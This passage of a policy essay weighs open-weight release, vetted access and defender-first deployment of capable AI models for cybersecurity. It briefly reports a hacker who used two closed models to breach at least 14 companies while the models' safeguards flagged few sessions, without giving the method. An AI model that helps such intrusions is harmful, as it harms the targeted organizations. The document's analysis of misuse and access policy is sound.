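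When open models are released in quick succession, each may add little risk beyond the one before and pass the marginal-risk test, even as total risk rises substantially within a year. A reviewer can avoid this problem by comparing each model with what attackers would have had if developers in general had been more cautious, which is close to the question Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask about the whole field. But no developer controls what the others release, and a company that holds back alone may prevent very little.

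Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the point about substitutes further. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into securing government and private systems instead. His main example is a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models from late 2025 to help break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. This is good evidence that ordinary safeguards can't tell an attacker from a professional tester when their requests look alike.

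Uren's point that only the user's intent distinguishes the two also supports vetted access, because identity checks and proof of authorization are the usual ways to learn something about intent. These checks can't restrain anyone who is content with an open model. Hardening computer systems would help in either case, so it is worth paying for whether or not access is restricted. But hardening is slow, and a restriction that delays attackers for a few months could provide some of the time needed.

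The third position is that defenders should get strong models first. OpenAI wants these models in the hands of "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use AI at scale, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for Glasswing. This position is strongest when a known group of defenders can act quickly on behalf of many others, as a browser maker or a large hosting company can. It helps less when protection depends on thousands of separate owners, most of whom will never apply for access.

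Developers also have a commercial reason to favor controlled access, which protects their subscription income and keeps customers dependent on them whether or not it gives defenders a head start. Commey notes that open release can be just as self-serving, since it can undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Neither motive proves that a policy is wrong, but both are reasons to ask for evidence about deployment.

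Commey would therefore end the window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organizations that can't act alone. A fixed date is easier to announce but can arrive before anyone is safer. If defenders fall behind on these milestones, however, the window could stay open long after attackers have found a substitute, and by then it would mainly delay the defenders who weren't selected. To address this, Commey would reopen the decision when a new foreign model appears, the cost of running one drops sharply, or promised fixes fail to arrive.
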